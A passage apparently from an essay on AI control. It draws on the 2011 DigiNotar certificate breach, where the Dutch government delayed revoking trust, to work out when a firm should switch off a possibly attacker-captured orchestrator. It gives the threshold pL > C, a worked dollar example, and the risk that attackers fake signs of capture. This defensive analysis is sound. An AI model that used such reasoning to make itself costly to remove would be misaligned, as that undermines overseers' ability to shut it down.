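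Revoking one certificate was easy, but withdrawing trust from DigiNotar as a whole was harder because it also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that Microsoft would stop trusting all of the company's certificates worldwide, but would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request. According to the technology magazine CIO, interior minister Piet Hein Donner explained that immediate withdrawal could block automatic communication between computers, and that replacing the certificates used for it would take longer than replacing the ones on websites. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government sites had nearly been shut down.

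The country that relied on DigiNotar most therefore kept trusting it longest, even though everyone knew about the breach. A firm with a single orchestrator could face the same choice. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls the orchestrator, L the expected loss from leaving a captured orchestrator in place for another day, and C the cost of removing it for that day. Immediate removal is worthwhile if

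pL > C

If leaving a captured orchestrator in place would lose the firm $100,000 (L) and removing it would cost $20,000 (C), the firm should remove it only when more than 20% sure that it has been captured. A working substitute that reduces C to $1,000 lowers that threshold to 1%. Acting on such weak evidence makes it easier for an attacker to make an uncompromised orchestrator look captured, but each false removal costs the firm only $1,000. The firm could measure C before an attack by switching the orchestrator off for an hour and seeing what stops.
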